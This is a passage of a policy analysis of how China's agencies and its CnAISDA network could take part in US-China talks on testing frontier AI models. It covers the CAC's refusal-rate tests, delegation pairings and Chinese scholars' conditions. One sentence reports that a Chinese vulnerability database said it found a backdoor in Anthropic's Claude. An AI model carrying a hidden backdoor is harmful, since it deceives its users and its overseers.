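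The CAC has the clearest power over AI companies, but it built its tests mainly to control political content. Under the 2024 requirements from its standards committee, TC260, a developer assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination. People then check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

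The CAC has begun to address risks beyond content. In September 2025, TC260 and the national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and it adds a system for grading risks. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, which Sheehan expects to become important in how China deals with frontier risks. The framework lists risks rather than tests, but it gives American evaluators an official Chinese text to discuss.

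The CAC also has access to President Xi through Cai Qi, his chief of staff. But it has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society. American evaluators would have to make sure that an exchange about hacking tests didn't end up helping with censorship.

The NDRC's role in AI policy is less public. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders gave the commission the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries but never announced it. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group to do this, but could not confirm it. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second agency to sign important AI regulations, which suggests that it does have this role. An American delegation could not look up what the NDRC is allowed to agree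 to, the way a foreign government can look up American negotiators' authority in Section 123.

The Foreign Ministry is easier to reach but has less power. Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the rank, technical staff and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home, and that it relies on outside scholars for advice. The Ministry of State Security has technical skill, since it takes part in tests for software flaws, but it is an intelligence service, so its presence in talks would worry Americans as much as the NSA's would worry the Chinese.

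None of these ministries commands the army, which has its own technology offices and answers to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI will have no effect in China unless that commission issues the orders. Economic officials running an AI dialogue could discuss the wording but could not apply it.

### CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad

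The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

The idea of a national institute gained ground in the summer of 2024. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it at a Beijing conference in June, and in July the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts also told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for the international network's first meeting that November.

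Chinese institutions then competed for the role. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and people put up several websites claiming to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed the United Nations a slide mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led a separate Beijing city institute, which appears to test Chinese models.

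The government brought existing organisations together in CnAISDA instead of choosing one of them. CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, three months too late for the founding meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which is more accurate than "association".

Its members include:

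- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which studies policy and advises the government
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that co-hosted the launch
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which build and test models
- CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry that tests AI systems and helps write standards
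- CCID, a think tank under the same ministry that works mainly on industrial development.

CCID is unlike the other members. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among members who are more worried about safety.

The people behind CnAISDA have more influence than the organisation. Andrew Yao, who signed the red-lines statements, received a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. CnAISDA's website doesn't list Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, but she wrote a newspaper article about the launch. CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

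In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. They found few signs that it would test models itself. The researchers believed its leaders' claim that they had the government's support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear.

Asia Society reported a year later, in June 2026, that CnAISDA still did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Sheehan, writing after the May summit, had heard that the network came under the NDRC, though it was not formally part of the government. He could not tell whether it had any power that its members lacked.

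CAISI would find such a partner hard to work with. If its evaluators asked how a new Chinese model had performed on a hacking test, CnAISDA would have to pass the question to a member. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, both members, might have used different tests and got different results. Neither could speak for the other or promise that the next model would take the same test. CAISI can at least report its own results and methods.

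CAISI's evaluators would face a further difficulty in meeting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because their own department, Commerce, put it on the Entity List in 2025. The list restricts American exports to the organisations named on it.

CnAISDA's network structure need not rule out cooperation. Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing organisations, and Canada and France belong to the international network. In France, Britain has an agreement with Inria, which is now one of several members of the French institute. Washington could similarly ask Beijing to name one CnAISDA member for each technical subject. Asia Society hopes that dialogue will push China to concentrate testing in a few members and give them more authority.

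### Sheehan's pairings and the missing body

Sheehan regards He Lifeng as the obvious counterpart for Treasury Secretary Bessent, the likely head of the US delegation, because He Lifeng leads China's economic relations with the United States and usually deals with Bessent. He Lifeng also used to run the NDRC, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Sheehan therefore suggests that the NDRC lead the working delegation, with other agencies taking charge when their subject comes up.

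If the NDRC doesn't lead, Sheehan expects the Foreign Ministry to do so through its Department of Arms Control, whose head also has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. He thinks that would be an improvement on the Geneva talks. The department would also be a closer match for the State Department's arms-control bureau than for the Treasury, so if Beijing changed its lead agency, the Americans could have the wrong person in charge. Sheehan warns that Washington can't simply choose whom it meets, because Beijing will have its own preferences about both delegations.

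Sheehan also says that the Chinese officials best able to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or interest in meeting them. He would therefore welcome party commissions in the talks, since they hold the real authority.

Asia Society finds that no single body in China combines the five functions. It also doubts that the Foreign and Commerce Ministries could get the security, military and planning agencies to back a promise. It focuses most on which officials can explain frontier AI to Xi and shape his view of the risks, and some of them may never meet an American.

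The two accounts are compatible because Sheehan pairs institutions one topic at a time, while Asia Society asks who could coordinate an agreement across agencies. Sheehan's pairings would be enough to plan a meeting. To carry out an agreement that several agencies share, China would also need someone with authority over all of them, and nobody below Xi and the top leadership clearly has it.

### Who would attend talks on testing before release

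The table applies the pairings to Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices. Neither government has published a list of participants, so the table shows a plausible one.

| Job | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Head the delegation | Bessent | He Lifeng |
| Run the working group | A Treasury or Commerce deputy | A senior CAC official |
| Explain the tests | CAISI | TC260's working group, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT |
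| Advise on cyber threats, outside the room | NSA | Ministry of State Security |
| Get the agencies to agree at home | Treasury, with the Super Intelligence Force | NDRC |
| Check the text | State Department | Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control |
| Make companies comply | Nobody, without a new law | CAC, with the industry ministry |

This works fairly well if the aim is only to exchange methods. CAISI could explain why it reproduced a developer's results before testing GLM-5.2. The CAC could describe what it asks of companies, and the Shanghai laboratory could explain how it looks for dangerous abilities. Each side could then improve its own tests without needing anyone's permission. But if Beijing sent only the CAC, CAISI might learn a lot about political content and little about hacking. If it sent only CnAISDA's scientists, CAISI would have a better technical discussion but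 not learn what Chinese companies are required to do.

Suppose the two sides promise to test every new frontier model's hacking ability before its release, using an agreed test. In China, TC260 could turn the test into a standard, and the CAC could require a result before accepting a company's filing. The industry ministry would probably co-sign the rule, as it has before. Unlike the United States, China has the power to require the test, but it has shown less evidence that its regulator can judge the result.

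The CAC's power is also limited. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. They also fit poorly when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The promise would need to define "release" to include publishing the weights, or it wouldn't apply when a Chinese open-weight model spreads abroad.

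He Lifeng would also have trouble giving the promise by himself. The CAC answers to Cai Qi, who sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, a level above He Lifeng. He Lifeng would need Cai's agreement, and in practice Xi's, before assuring Bessent that the CAC would change its rules. Bessent has a similar problem. He runs neither Commerce nor the NSA, so he too would have to persuade people outside his own chain of command.

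The best arrangement for this item would be a joint working group led by CAISI and the CAC, with one named Chinese laboratory joining the CAC. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent would receive the group's results twice a year and take any promise to their presidents. The CAC and the laboratory would have to attend together, because the laboratory can explain a test but only the CAC can impose it.

### Who has spoken for China since May 2026

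Trade officials have conducted most of the talks so far. Sheehan notes reports that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, helped Bessent prepare the dialogue before the May summit, although the Finance Ministry has little to do with AI policy. After the summit, the Foreign Ministry announced the agreement.

He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York in September, joined by Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the Commerce Ministry then placed the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, with He Lifeng and Bessent in charge.

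That matches the two sides in rank and gives them a regular line of contact, but AI can easily drop off the agenda. He spoke to Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer by video on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes a discussion of trade and China's "serious concern" over new American restrictions, but does not mention AI. The official account is short, so AI may have come up, but Beijing did not think it worth reporting even though the next AI session was due in three weeks.

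UDN reported later that month that the two teams had discussed the agenda and participants in several rounds, online and in person. None of these accounts names an official from the CAC or a scientist from CnAISDA. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, whose inclusion would be some indication of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want from the talks

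China treats its AI dialogue with the United States as one channel among several. In September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the UN, China has the support of many developing countries, which take no part in the bilateral talks.

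In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that US-China cooperation should not create a "G2" in which two powers run AI for everyone else. He would take the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. An American body should therefore expect Beijing to ask that some results go to a wider group, and should decide early which results it would agree to share.

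China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, and it has since opened in Shanghai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. WAICO could offer other governments a place to discuss AI with China, but it would not help Washington find out who in Beijing can order a test, which still depends on Chinese ministries.

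Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets out the most detailed conditions for the bilateral talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, summarizes them. Cai wants exchanges to be reciprocal, limited to high-risk subjects and open to developing countries' concerns. She supports sharing incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into American rules for assessing risk. A secret American threshold that Chinese companies had to respect would fail that condition.

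It is less clear who is demanding access to models, because Asia Society doesn't name the researchers. Cai and Xiao both ask for exchanges about methods, which either government could agree to without handing over a model. Washington should find out whether Chinese officials want access before it treats the demand as an obstacle. If they do, they can cite Cai's principle of reciprocity, because CAISI can already download the leading Chinese models.

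Chinese evaluators have also publicly criticized American products. Xiao writes that the China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. CAISI has similarly criticized Chinese models, so each side would enter talks with a grievance about the other's testers.

Chips are the other sensitive subject. Sun told AFP in May that discussing them in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in September, so the Americans seem to have accepted the idea, at least for that session. But He and Bessent still handle both subjects. Xiao goes further and wants both governments to hold off on new sanctions or technology restrictions just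 before a session. Washington did not hold off before Shenzhen.

Chinese officials are more willing to discuss accidents and misuse than a slower pace of development. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development, the Foreign Ministry dismissed their calls as "fear-mongering". But Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July to safety, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. If an American delegation opened with incident reporting, it would be raising something Xi has already asked his officials to build.

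Even so, Xiao concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, leaving the United States to shape much of it. She proposes a technical working group that meets regularly, and expert meetings in third countries where scientists can speak without worrying that they will have trouble traveling later. For emergencies, she would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies and add a fuller crisis system later. Washington could accept the idea of named contacts immediately, but it would need to ask for one in the CAC as well as one in the Commerce Ministry, because the trade officials who now run the dialogue would have to call the CAC before they could answer.
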